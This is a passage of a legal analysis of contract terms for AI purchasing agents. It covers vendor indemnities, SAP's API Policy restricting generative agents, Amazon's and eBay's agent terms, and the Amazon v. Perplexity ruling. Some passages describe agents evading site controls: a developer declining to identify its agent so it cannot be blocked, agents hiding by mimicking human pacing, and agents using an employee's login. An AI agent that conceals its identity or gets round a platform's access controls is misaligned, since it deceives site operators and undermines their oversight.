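Real vendor terms have not all moved this way. Cognition makes the coding agent Devin, but its *Master Services Agreement* calls the company "Licensor" and grants customers a right to "access and use" its services. The *AI Functionality Terms* of GitLab, a software-development platform, recognise that AI features may "conduct actions", but use the defined term "Actions" mainly to limit GitLab's responsibility. Customers must evaluate all Actions before relying on them, which is possible for a proposed code change but not for an action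 that takes effect at once. GitLab's indemnity covers certain claims about Output but not claims about Actions. If the customer hosts the AI model itself, GitLab accepts no liability for Actions, or at most $1,000 where the law doesn't allow a full exclusion.

The wide definition in the Vorys wording helps the customer because the vendor's indemnity depends on it. But if a vendor used the same definition in a clause requiring the customer to supervise every "AI Agent", the customer would have to supervise even a drafting aid.

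A customer can also avoid the threshold question. *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services* (Bridge, Costales et al., 2026) offers model terms for buyers, and the general definitions in those terms include neither agents nor actions. The terms define "AI Services" to include the whole technical stack, which should cover the vendor's scaffold, and "Outputs" to include "other results" that the model generates. A buyer could argue that a mistaken order is one of those results. But these definitions don't limit what an agent may do, so the parties would still need an authority table.

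### New tools and changed settings

Suppose a company licenses the purchasing assistant as a drafting aid, and seven months later the vendor adds a tool that submits orders. Clifford Chance warns that vendors are releasing such features faster than contracts change. Under the Vorys definition, the assistant was already an agent, so the agent clauses applied from the start. If the agent clauses cover only software that executes tasks, the assistant becomes an agent on the day of the update, perhaps without anyone at the company noticing. Under Common Paper's addendum, the terms stay the same, and Common Paper promises that new versions of the addendum will not affect agreements that use an earlier one. This protects both sides from surprise amendments, but terms about Output still govern a product that now places orders.

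The last row of the authority table covers this case. If the new tool can cancel orders and the table doesn't mention cancellations, the assistant may not cancel orders until the parties agree on a new row. Without the last row, the vendor could argue that the assistant may do anything the table doesn't forbid.

The customer also needs to know about the update, and a change-control clause is meant to ensure this. Many suggested clauses focus on the AI model. Morgan Lewis mentions notice of material changes to the "AI model or data sources". The National Law Review's *Contract Architecture* (2026) advises defining the model together with its update mechanisms, although it also calls for commitments on change management. Bridge and colleagues list "Model Version Pinning", or keeping a customer on one version of a model, among possible future issues. But the ordering tool is part of the scaffold,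 so the vendor could add it without changing the model or its data.

Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) has a better list for this purpose. It puts changes to model versions under joint control, along with material changes to prompts, integrations, escalation rules and agent permissions. Customers should add the default approval setting to that list, since a vendor can change it for everyone at once. Before accepting a change, they could test it in what Morgan Lewis calls shadow mode, in which the agent runs in parallel without affecting live decisions. For example, the updated assistant might draft orders for two weeks while the clerk continues to do the buying.

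Pavolotsky and Washburn (2026), in *Securing and Contracting Agentic AI*, expect that today's best clauses may be obsolete within 12 to 24 months, and recommend reviewing contracts at least once a year. They also warn that strong wording can give customers a false sense of security. For example, a customer with a right to be told about updates gains little if the notices go to an inbox that nobody reads.

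Deciding who should pay is harder when the customer changes the approval setting. Say an employee turns off approvals because they are slow, and the assistant places a $4,000 order that the table reserves for human approval. The assistant is still an "AI Agent" and the order was unauthorised, but the vendor would call this misconfiguration, one of Mayer Brown's exceptions.

The customer has a better argument under the Vorys clauses, in which the vendor promises to configure the service so that the agent cannot "knowingly exceed" an approval requirement, and indemnifies the customer for unauthorised actions caused by a breach of the vendor's commitments. The customer could argue that a vendor that let any employee switch off approvals had not configured the service properly. To prevent this dispute, the contract should state who may change the setting and require the vendor to lock it for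 everyone else and log each change.

### Agents assembled from parts

Many companies hire an integrator, a firm that builds a working system from other firms' products. For a purchasing assistant, one vendor might provide the model, another the software that runs it in a loop, and a third the connection to suppliers' catalogues. The integrator writes the prompts and sets the spending limits. Together these parts form the assistant, but each vendor's contract may describe only a model, a platform or a connector.

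Adding the Vorys definition to the integrator's contract might not solve the problem. In its guidance on integration, Mayer Brown assumes that the customer contracts directly with the suppliers of the AI tools, and that the customer or its AI provider hosts them. Under that arrangement, the integrator could argue that it neither supplied nor operated an AI-enabled component, because it contributed only prompts and some ordinary code.

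Mayer Brown's general principle is that responsibility should follow control, so an integrator that chose the parts and configured the agent should be responsible for the result. The firm admits that this is hard to apply when the cause of a failure might be the customer's data, a supplier's model update or an outage. Integrators resist broad guarantees for the same reason. The AI suppliers' indemnities are typically narrow and can leave some of the customer's potential losses uncovered. Evidence can also be split across several providers' records, and Bristows advises the parties to agree in advance how they will deal with this.

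A customer can reduce the problem by defining the agent as the assembled system, including its model, prompts, tools, permissions and loop, "whoever supplies them". The integrator's contract can then make the integrator responsible for how the parts work together, even if it accepts no liability for faults in the model. Vercel, a web-hosting company, addressed a related problem by revising its terms. It told customers that the changes were meant to clarify shared responsibility when an AI system acts on an account, whether the system is Vercel's or a third-party tool that the customer connected.

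### The word "knowingly"

The word "knowingly" in the Vorys commitment that an agent "cannot knowingly exceed" its limits gives the vendor a defence when the agent exceeds them by mistake. For example, an agent allowed to spend $500 on an order might misread a price of £450 as $450 and submit the order. This exceeds the limit, since £450 is worth more than $500, but the vendor can argue that the agent did not do so knowingly.

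Courts have long experience of deciding what a person or company knew, but what would count as knowledge in an AI model is much less clear. The customer might search the log for text the model generated about the limit before exceeding it. If the customer found only a wrong conversion, it would have trouble proving a breach, even though a spending limit should stop careless mistakes of this kind.

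The Vorys indemnity partly makes up for this. It also covers unauthorised actions caused by the "failure of Provider-controlled authorization safeguards", and that part doesn't depend on knowledge. If the vendor's spending check should have blocked the £450 order, the customer may be able to recover its losses under this part. If the vendor never built a check, it could argue that this part doesn't apply because no safeguard existed.

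The simplest solution is to delete "knowingly". A vendor can reasonably promise that an agent cannot exceed a monetary limit, because ordinary code outside the model can convert the currency, add up the total and block any order over the limit. Such code can also enforce a rule about human approval. A vendor has better grounds to resist an absolute promise about an instruction such as "buy only what the office needs", because no simple check can determine whether the office needs another 40 reams of paper.

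## SAP's rule on AI systems that call its software

A company can negotiate good terms with an AI agent's vendor and still have no right to connect the agent to the software it needs to do its work. SAP, a German company, makes software that large businesses use to run their finances, purchasing, stock, production and staff records. A company's SAP system might hold the number of reams of paper left in the stockroom, the approved suppliers and the price agreed with each one. A purchasing assistant would need this information to work out what to order and from whom.

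A program can use SAP's APIs to look up an order, record a delivery or start a payment run without clicking through screens. In April 2026, SAP restricted outside agents' access to these APIs in its *API Policy* (SAP, 2026), which is about a page long. The policy is part of SAP's product documentation, so it reaches customers without negotiation, much like an AI developer's linked usage policy.

### The wording of section 2.2.2

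The policy first limits all programs, whether or not they use AI. In general, a program may call only published APIs, which SAP lists in its online catalogue or identifies in its product documentation, and only for their documented purpose. Section 2.2.2 then prohibits using APIs for "interaction or integration" with AI systems that are "(semi-) autonomous or generative" and that "plan, select, or execute sequences of API calls". Routes that SAP has endorsed are exempt.

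SAP doesn't define "semi-autonomous". Software that stops for approval at every step could qualify, as could software that stops only before a payment. But a customer gains little by arguing that its software isn't semi-autonomous, because the words "or generative" extend the rule to AI systems that aren't autonomous. The purchasing assistant runs on a language model, which is generative AI.

An AI system falls under the rule if any one of the three verbs applies to it, as in the Vorys definition of an agent. An assistant that plans the calls is therefore covered even if an ordinary program makes them. The AI system doesn't need to call the API itself, since the ban covers API use for "interaction" with it. If an ordinary program fetches stock levels from SAP and passes them to the assistant, which then plans the next calls, the program is arguably using the API in a prohibited way.

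Section 2.2.2 of SAP's rule doesn't mention human review. The rule still applies when a clerk approves an order, because the model planned or selected the calls that led to it. Under the American electronic-agent statutes, by contrast, a clerk's approval can mean that the software doesn't meet the definition of an electronic agent for that order.

The word "sequences" narrows the rule most. A feature that makes one fixed call, such as fetching an invoice for a model to summarise, may fall outside the rule. A purchase usually takes several calls, to check the stock, find the supplier, compare the price and enter the order.

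Section 3 bars customers, partners and third parties from getting around the controls through proxies, gateways, intermediary services, custom code or impersonation. A small program that a company wrote to relay the assistant's requests to SAP would be custom code, and giving the assistant a clerk's password would probably be impersonation. SAP may respond by slowing, suspending or ending access.

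### Applying the rule to the purchasing assistant

The table shows the likely result when a system connects directly to SAP's published APIs for a documented purpose, without an endorsed route.

| System | Direct connection |
|---|---|
| 1: drafts only | Barred if it looks up data in SAP |
| 2: person approves each order | Barred |
| 3: person approves plan | Barred |
| 4: second model approves | Barred |
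| 5: scheduled, with limit | Barred |
| Fixed script that an AI model wrote | Probably allowed |
| Person pastes in calls that an AI model composed | Arguable |
| Conventional scheduled job | Allowed |

How the rule applies to Configuration 1 depends on where the assistant gets its information. If a clerk gives it a spreadsheet of stock levels, it doesn't use the APIs. In CustomerThink's *SAP Draws a Perimeter around Agentic AI* (2026), the analyst Thomas Wieberneit calls this "detached AI", a term he also uses for tools that write code or search SAP's documentation. He reads section 2.2.2 as aimed at "attached AI", which works on a company's live SAP system.

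A script written by an AI model is harder to classify. Suppose a company asks a model to write a script that checks the stock every night and reorders paper if fewer than 50 reams remain. The script then runs for a year without the model. Read literally, the rule could bar the script because an AI system planned its sequence of calls. In defending the policy, SAP also described the older APIs as built mostly for integrations that people wrote.

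The better reading is that the rule allows the script, because no AI system is involved when it runs. According to Techzine (2026), SAP's chief customer officer, Thomas Saueressig, said that clear, rule-based processes should use standard automation through the public APIs. In a compliance brief, SAP (2026) distinguishes agents from rule-based automation because agents "reason over variable inputs using a model". Under the opposite reading, two identical scripts would oddly have a different legal status if a programmer typed one and a model generated the other, and SAP couldn't tell them apart from their traffic.

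Whether the rule applies still depends on how the model wrote the script. If it worked from documentation, the rule is unlikely to apply. If a coding agent tested drafts against the live SAP system, the rule applied to those tests because the agent was selecting and executing calls. The rule would also apply if a model rewrote the script every night in response to the latest stock figures, because it would be planning each night's calls.

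A clerk might ask a chatbot which API calls would order 40 reams of paper, then paste them into a tool that sends them to SAP. The chatbot has planned a sequence, but the clerk can argue that they used the API to buy paper, not to interact with a chatbot. That argument is much weaker if the clerk pastes each result back so that the chatbot can choose the next call, because the clerk is then doing by hand what a scaffold's loop does automatically. SAP would struggle to detect either version, since the calls arrive under a real employee's login. Wieberneit argues that SAP cannot reliably distinguish an agent's traffic from a person's even when no human relays the calls.

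SAP's ban on AI systems doesn't apply to a conventional scheduled job, which contains no AI, even if the job places orders overnight without supervision. A company therefore has more freedom to run such a job than to use an AI assistant, even if a clerk approves every order the assistant places. The job must still comply with SAP's other controls, including a separate ban on large-scale data extraction.

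Problems arise when an agent starts a conventional job. Techzine gives the example of disputing a fraudulent card charge, which should follow the same steps every time. Saueressig would advise automating it without an agent. But if an outside agent receives the complaint, Techzine argues, the policy doesn't let it call the API to start the process. An SAP customer could reply that one call to a fixed workflow isn't a "sequence". That defence depends on the meaning of that word, and it is weaker if the agent chooses between several workflows, because it is then arguably selecting a sequence.

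### The routes that SAP endorses

SAP describes the endorsed routes mainly in its online Architecture Center, rather than in the policy itself. Two open protocols are central to them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives an agent a standard way to find and use tools, including APIs. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent hand a task to another.

With A2A, the purchasing assistant would ask Joule, SAP's own AI assistant, to order the paper, and SAP's agents would work out which calls to make. With SAP's MCP Gateway, the purchasing assistant would choose the steps itself, using tools the company had made available. The gateway can give each agent its own credentials, limit its traffic and record what it does.

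Suppose the company switches configuration 5 from a direct connection to the MCP Gateway. The same model still buys the same goods on the same schedule, with the same spending limit and nobody monitoring it, but SAP's policy now allows the assistant it previously prohibited. Section 2.2.2 identifies AI systems in terms of their capabilities, but whether a system may operate depends on how it connects to SAP's software.

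A2A may add autonomy, because a second agent also makes decisions. In its compliance brief, SAP describes its Joule Agents as pursuing objectives "autonomously across multiple steps" without a separate human instruction for each action. SAP's own agents thus fit the description of the systems that section 2.2.2 restricts, but they comply because they work inside SAP's architecture.

Using the right protocol does not by itself satisfy SAP's rule. SAP's *Model Context Protocol Adapter* documents a tool that lets customers offer their own applications to agents through MCP. SAP warns that the adapter is not an endorsed route under section 2.2.2 and that customers must not use it as a proxy for SAP's application APIs. The purchasing assistant could therefore use the adapter to read a stock-counting app the company built, but not to reach SAP's own purchasing functions.

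SAP also lets customers use MCP servers from other suppliers, on conditions set out in its Architecture Center. Each connection must authenticate the caller, and each call must carry the agent's identity as well as the user's. The server must stay within SAP's rate limits and meet security requirements. SAP doesn't require a person to approve the agent's actions.

One condition is circular. The customer must follow the whole API Policy, especially its general controls, which include the requirement in section 2.2.2 to use an endorsed route. SAP presumably intends the page itself to be the endorsement. A customer planning to spend heavily on such a server would be wise to follow Wieberneit's advice and get written confirmation from SAP, since an account manager's verbal assurance isn't a contract term.

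The ban also took effect before some of the main routes were ready. According to ASUG's *SAP API Policy Overview* (2026), a user group's report on an SAP webinar, the MCP Gateway began rolling out on 30 June, and the dedicated A2A gateway was still to come. By late October, SAP's chief technology officer, Philipp Herzig, was saying that the agent gateway gave outside agents "full interoperability" (Tredger, *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule*, 2026).

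### SAP's reasons

SAP's most concrete reason is the load on its systems. At the webinar, SAP's Christof Momm said that agents with too little context often use trial and error, which multiplies their calls. In some products, traffic had grown so much that SAP had to slow down some customers to protect others on the same system. Momm compared the APIs to a road for human drivers that autonomous trucks had begun to use. In May 2026 slides for user groups, SAP claimed that automated AI traffic was growing "several times faster than human activity" and made up a significant share of all requests, but it gave no percentage.

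Heavy traffic is a good reason for rate limits, which several SAP products already had, but a weaker one for a rule about AI. The rule bars an assistant that makes 12 calls a day from using a direct connection, while a badly written script that makes 50,000 is subject only to the general controls on load and data extraction.

Security is a better reason for the rule, because the risk depends on how an agent connects to SAP. In a sponsored article on VentureBeat, Anirban Majumdar of SAP points out that many companies connect agents to SAP through MCP servers built by outside developers. Attackers can compromise those servers or the software packages they rely on. In the week SAP published the policy, an attack compromised hundreds of packages, including some that SAP developers use. Requiring vetted connections would reduce this risk even if the agents stayed the same.

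Majumdar also argues that an agent that reads sales orders, deliveries and invoices learns how SAP's data model connects them. That model reflects SAP's knowledge of how businesses work, and SAP has spent five decades building it. Constellation Research's *How much oxygen will SAP's new API suck up at Sapphire?* quotes SAP's chief executive, Christian Klein, as saying of this material that "we are going to protect that". This concern may help explain why human approval makes no difference under the rule, since a clerk who checks every order doesn't stop the agent from learning the data model. Protecting the model also serves SAP's commercial interest, although Majumdar rejects the view that the policy is mainly a commercial move.

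SAP also says that its routes work better. In Majumdar's example, a query about an employee's manager and colleagues used 565,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) through a standard MCP connection. A connection with more business context used 80,000, which cut the cost from $1.70 to $0.24. If that saving is typical, it gives customers a good reason to choose SAP's routes, but it doesn't explain why SAP needs to ban the others.

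### The dispute with customers

DSAG, the German-speaking SAP user group, quickly objected. In *New SAP API Policy* (2026), published on 29 April, it complained that the catalogue and "unspecified" product documentation had no clear status in customers' contracts. If SAP can change what counts as a published API by editing a web page, customers can't rely on the connections they have built. DSAG understood that the policy would at first apply mainly to new customers and contracts, but it wanted the policy to protect existing connections explicitly. It also asked for clear prices and more time to adapt, and suggested that the restrictions went further than technically necessary.

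SAP answered largely in a separate FAQ. According to the slides' summary of those answers, customers may use any outside AI platform that connects through an endorsed architecture. SAP will discuss a problem with the customer before restricting access, and there are "no automatic blocks or penalty models". The slides also describe the rule as covering "autonomous AI agents", omitting the broader words "semi-" and "generative".

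These answers are more generous than the policy, which doesn't promise any discussion before SAP suspends access. SAP explained at the webinar that the policy sets the legal framework and the FAQ explains how to work within it. SAP (2026) notes on the FAQ's download page that the FAQ may change. A customer that relies on one of its answers should therefore ask for the same promise in its contract.

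*SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* (2026), published in May by the analyst firm Forrester, noted that SAP was offering its agent-building tool free until the end of 2026 and A2A connections free with no cap, but had not published prices for 2027. Customers might rebuild their agents around SAP's routes before learning what those routes would cost. Many of them remember *SAP v Diageo*, in which SAP sought large fees for indirect use of its software. Customers who use an endorsed route must also still pay the existing document fees. Wieberneit points out that if an agent creates 10,000 invoices in SAP, the customer owes those fees wherever the agent runs.

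SAP's partners told Techzine anonymously that they expected the approach to be unsustainable, using terms such as "lock-in" and "walled garden". Techzine contrasted SAP with Salesforce and ServiceNow, two other makers of business software, whose systems outside agents can call directly. Salesforce had just opened its data, workflows and actions to outside agents, with more than 60 new MCP tools, and ServiceNow had made a similar announcement. With A2A, the customer's model interprets the request and then SAP's model does so again, which costs more and makes the outcome less predictable.

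SAP and Salesforce do differ, but less than it first appears. According to CustomerThink, Salesforce had earlier stopped some outside AI tools from indexing messages in Slack, its workplace chat product. Techzine and Forrester also described SAP's position in May, when A2A through Joule appeared to be the main way for outside agents to connect. By early July, SAP was allowing other suppliers' MCP servers, so an outside agent no longer had to go through Joule.

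The rule could affect a large share of SAP's customers. Techzine cites a DSAG survey in which only 3% of customers used Joule in production, while 77% of those active in AI used Microsoft's Copilot. Saueressig objected that fewer than 100 organisations had taken part. In October, however, DSAG's chairman said most member companies were using other suppliers' AI products, according to Inside IT's *DSAG fordert Roadmaps statt KI-Visionen* (2026). By then, DSAG was mainly asking SAP for firm dates and working products.

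### The June patch and enforcement since

On 9 June 2026, SAP released a security patch that blocks certain calls to ODP-RFC, an internal interface that some customers used to copy large amounts of data out of SAP. The patch blocks these calls whether or not the program making them uses AI, so it does not enforce the rule on AI agents, although Forrester described it as the start of the policy's enforcement. A manufacturer that used the interface to copy its accounts to an analytics system every night could lose that connection without using any AI, while an agent calling a published API would be unaffected. All for One (2026), an SAP partner, advised customers in July to treat the issues separately.

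Customers who depend on ODP-RFC can suspend the patch until 31 December 2026 while they move to something else. They can still get the same data through another interface, ODP over OData. As of July, ODP-RFC was the only interface SAP had classed as unpermitted, though Momm expected more to follow.

SAP does not appear to have introduced a similar technical block for AI agents, and there are no public reports of it cutting off a customer for using one. The April text still appears to be in force in early December 2026. Wieberneit had predicted that within months SAP would issue a new version that included a maintained list of endorsed routes, protected existing connections and replaced the ban with fair-use limits.

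SAP instead widened the exception by changing its guidance. When it accepted other suppliers' MCP servers, agents that had been prohibited became permitted without any change to section 2.2.2. SAP could narrow the exception the same way. SAPinsider expects enforcement when customers renew their contracts, which is also when they have the most bargaining power. A customer could then get SAP to name the agent's route in the contract and promise to keep endorsing it for the full term.

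## Amazon's and eBay's terms for automated buyers and sellers

Amazon and eBay also restrict software that uses their services on someone's behalf. Unlike SAP, they deal mostly with shoppers and small sellers, who accept standard terms without negotiating. Amazon's terms depend on whether software is operating in its store, while eBay's also mention whether a person reviewed the order.

### Amazon's seller contract

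Businesses that sell through Amazon accept its Business Solutions Agreement. Amazon's notice to sellers, *Business Solutions Agreement updates effective March 4, 2026*, announced a new definition of "Agent" and a separate Agent Policy. According to the notice, AI agents must clearly identify themselves as automated systems, comply with the Agent Policy at all times, and stop accessing Amazon's services if Amazon asks. Anyone who kept selling after 4 March accepted the changes.

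The notice doesn't quote the new definition, and it is unclear whether its three duties apply to ordinary software. Amazon announces requirements for "automated software or AI agents", but introduces the duties with "All AI agents must". A seller could argue that Amazon may restrict a simple script but doesn't require it to identify itself.

Firms that advise sellers have read the change more broadly. In *Amazon's New AI Rules Go Live March 4*, written for the agency Canopy Management, Kessler (2026) takes "Agent" to mean any automated software or AI system that accesses Amazon's services. Under this reading, all three duties apply even to programs that contain no AI.

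Sellers used repricing scripts long before today's AI models. A desk lamp seller's script might check rival prices every 15 minutes and undercut the lowest by a cent, but never go below $14. On Kessler's reading, this script is an Agent, but SAP's rule on AI systems and the Vorys definition would both exclude it because it contains no AI.

Kessler also includes advertising tools and internal scripts, and thinks that basic order-fulfilment scripts probably qualify. *Amazon BSA agent policy 2026* (2026), from SellerSprite, which makes research tools for sellers, even counts a profit calculator that pulls live data from a seller's account. Both companies sell software or advice to worried sellers, so they have a reason to read the policy broadly, but the words "automated software" do support their reading.

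In replies to Amazon's notice, one seller said their company used software to fetch new orders and send back tracking numbers, and asked for more detail because "automated software" could be broad. Another asked whether GETIDA, a service that claims reimbursements from Amazon for sellers, would count as an Agent. A third complained that Amazon scrapes other shops' prices but won't let sellers scrape their own listings. PPC Land, a marketing news site, found no official answer to the GETIDA question when it reported on the thread, and noted that the announcement sets no threshold of automation at which software becomes an Agent.

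EcomCrew's *Amazon Just Banned AI Agents From Its Seller Platform* has a misleading title, since the terms allow agents that meet the three duties. According to the article, the burden falls mainly on the companies that make the tools. That is true of the technical work, because the lamp seller can't change how a vendor's program identifies itself. But if the vendor ignores a request to stop, the seller has more to lose, because the seller's account is at risk while the vendor may lose a customer. Under a 2025 version of the agreement, Amazon could suspend an account if the seller didn't fix a material breach within seven days of a notice.

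Many tools may already comply because they connect through Amazon's official API for sellers, which requires registered developer credentials, so Amazon can tell whose program is calling. SellerSprite treats these credentials as a form of self-identification. This reading is sensible, but as of late June Amazon had not published a detailed technical specification to confirm it.

### Amazon's terms for shoppers

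Shoppers accept a different document, Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025), which defines an "Agent" as "any software or service that takes autonomous or semi-autonomous action" for a person or entity, or on their instructions. The agent terms apply to anyone who uses, allows or enables an Agent to interact with Amazon's services. *Agent Transparency and Technical Requirements*, a record kept by the terms-monitoring service ConductAtlas, shows the same requirements in force in August 2026.

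The definition doesn't mention AI, purchases or human review. Like SAP's policy, it leaves "semi-autonomous" undefined. It would probably cover a browser extension that tries 12 discount codes at checkout after one click from the shopper.

Amazon requires an Agent to include "Agent/" followed by its name in the user-agent string of every request, the line of text in which a browser or other program describes itself to a website. The Agent must not imitate the speed of human typing, solve the puzzles that websites use to keep computers out, or evade a block. If asked whether it is a person or a computer, it must answer truthfully.

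Meeting these requirements doesn't guarantee access. Amazon may limit any Agent "at our sole discretion", and an agent that identifies itself is easy to block. Developers therefore have a strong reason not to comply, which was the underlying cause of Amazon's dispute with Perplexity.

### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet with a built-in AI assistant. A user logged in to Amazon can ask the assistant to find and buy something. According to the appeals court, as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the browser view, sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, and receives instructions for navigating the site. Amazon sees a visit from the user's own browser and account.

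According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to interact with its store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Comet assistant. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law.

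Amazon argued that a customer's permission was not enough, because Amazon owns the servers and had refused access. According to PPC Land, it also complained that automated agents impose "operational burdens and costs" on its advertising systems, since it has to filter out visits by software. Advertising brought Amazon $17.7 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Perplexity replied that the assistant needs no separate permission from Amazon because it acts as the user, doing what the user asks in the user's own account.

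Amazon won at first. In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* quotes her finding of strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". She ordered Perplexity to stop accessing password-protected parts of Amazon's systems and to destroy its copies of Amazon's data.

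Perplexity appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The court suspended the order during the appeal, according to Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), Mozilla and three other organisations filed a brief supporting Perplexity. Law360's *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* reports that at the June hearing, one judge worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the order under a computer-fraud law that long predates software like Perplexity's.

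On 4 August, a panel of the court vacated the injunction because Amazon was unlikely to win under either statute. The federal law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court read this as referring to a person (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). On this reading, the user had accessed Amazon's computers with the help of a tool, and Perplexity had not accessed them. The California law is broader, but the panel held that it also concerns the person who accesses a computer or causes the access.

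The panel distinguished *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which the same court had held a company liable for continuing to use Facebook accounts, with their owners' permission, after Facebook told it to stop. It did so because Comet's users reached Amazon through their own computers. It also relied on the rule that courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, since Amazon's theory might have made ordinary shoppers criminals. On the public interest, the court said an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as reported in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

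The Ninth Circuit's ruling was the first by a federal appeals court on how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) applies to AI agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026) goes too far in concluding that retailers now face agent traffic that "no statute lets them bar". The panel considered two statutes, on an early record, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what its assistant does. It added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access "via private terms of service for its users".

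Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then followed the footnote and filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). Amazon also accuses Perplexity in the complaint of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted.

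### Who breaks the contract

The assistant can be a mere tool under the federal law and still be an "Agent" under Amazon's terms, because the court was deciding who had accessed a computer, whereas Amazon's definition depends on what the software does.

The court's reasoning may help Amazon against its own customers. If the user counts as the visitor to the store, then the user breaks the Conditions of Use by sending an unannounced agent. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against users. A shop would rarely want to sue its customers, but Amazon can instead close their accounts and cancel their orders at its discretion under the Conditions of Use.

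A contract claim against the agent's developer is less straightforward because Amazon's terms, though written to cover anyone who enables an Agent, bind a developer only if it has accepted them. Amazon could argue that the developer accepted them by using Amazon's services, perhaps while testing the product.

Goldman also thinks the opinion invites courts to examine how much a provider helps its users, and that at some undefined point the provider would become the legally relevant actor. The purchasing assistant resembles Comet if it runs in a browser on the clerk's laptop. If it runs overnight on the vendor's servers, with a stored password and no user present, the vendor can't safely rely on the August ruling.

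### eBay's clause on human review

eBay's user agreement already prohibited robots, scrapers and "other automated means" of accessing its services without permission. Value Added Resource's *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents* sets out the old and new wording. The new version, in effect since 20 February 2026, adds three examples of automated means. They are "buy-for-me agents", "LLM-driven bots" (LLM stands for large language model), and "any end-to-end flow that attempts to place orders without human review".

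The last example depends on whether a human reviews the order. The word "human" means that approval by a second AI model isn't enough, and "attempts" means that failed orders count too. But the clause doesn't specify when the review must happen or what the reviewer must look at. The federal electronic-agent statute is clearer about timing because it refers to review at the time of the action.

eBay's new clause is much wider than the ban on agents "autonomously placing orders" described in E-Commerce Times' *eBay Passes on Agentic Shopping*. It bans automated access "for any purpose", and its three examples don't narrow that ban because they follow the words "including, without limitation". If a clerk approves every order that an AI model prepares on eBay, the software meets the condition on human review but is still an LLM-driven bot.

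eBay can make exceptions by giving permission. EMARKETER's *Ebay joins Amazon in tightening control over AI shopping agents* presumes that the ban spares OpenAI's shopping agent, because eBay was a partner in its trial, but not the tools of Amazon and Perplexity. Amazon is thus on the other side of the dispute here. Its Buy for Me feature purchases goods from other shops for Amazon's customers, and EcommerceBytes' *eBay Bans AI Shopping Agents, Updates Arbitration Provision* gives it as an example of what eBay's new terms prohibit.

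### The purchasing assistant in both stores

The table covers a purchasing assistant that uses the ordinary website, without special permission, through an account that has no extra terms for businesses. eBay's clause has two columns because the review test is only one part of it.

| System | Amazon: is it an "Agent" in the store? | eBay: does it order without human review? | eBay: does the whole clause prohibit it? |
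|---|---|---|---|
| 1: drafts only | Only if it visits Amazon | No | Only if it visits eBay |
| 2: person approves each order | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3: person approves plan | Yes | Arguable | Yes |
| 4: second model approves | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5: scheduled, with limit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed script that reorders paper | Probably | Yes | Yes |

If the answer is "yes", the assistant may continue on Amazon as long as it identifies itself, follows the other requirements and Amazon hasn't told it to leave. On eBay, it needs permission before it starts.

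One click can easily satisfy a review test. Suppose the assistant searches for office chairs, chooses a seller, fills the basket, enters the delivery address and then asks a clerk to press the payment button, which the clerk does in two seconds. A person has arguably reviewed the order, although the software made every choice that mattered. A stricter clause could require the reviewer to see the item, seller, quantity and total, but the clerk could still approve the order without reading them.

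The clerk's click makes no difference under Amazon's terms, because the assistant was operating in the store before the clerk got involved. This rule fits Amazon's complaints better than a review test would. According to Constantin, Amazon objects that agents bypass the personalisation built into its shopping pages. A clerk who sees only the finished basket also misses the recommendations and advertisements. A review test would be more useful to a shop worried mainly about mistaken orders and returns.

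### Checking who is visiting

Amazon's requirement that agents identify themselves relies largely on their honesty. The visitor's own software writes the user-agent string, so an agent can leave out its name or give another agent's name.

A website can check whether a visitor is the agent it claims to be if the operator publishes the agent's network addresses. Amazon does this for Amzn-SearchBot, which collects pages for Amazon's search features, so a site can reject a visitor that uses the bot's name from a different address. But according to Known Agents' *What is AmazonBuyForMe?*, Amazon publishes no verification method for the agent behind Buy for Me, so "any client can claim its identity".

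Address lists don't work for an assistant in the user's own browser, since its requests come from the user's home or office connection. A cryptographic signature would work better. The payment protocol for shopping agents described earlier already has agents sign purchases with their own keys, and an agent could sign its page requests in a similar way. The signature would prove which agent was visiting, but a missing signature wouldn't prove that the visitor was a person.

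A website has to look for clues to find agents that don't announce themselves. Known Agents suggests looking for sessions that move through pages faster or more methodically than a typical person would. This can flag people by mistake and miss some agents. An office manager who reorders the same 12 items every Monday may look like a machine, and an agent can pause between clicks. Amazon prohibits agents from imitating human speed, but a successful imitation is hard to detect.

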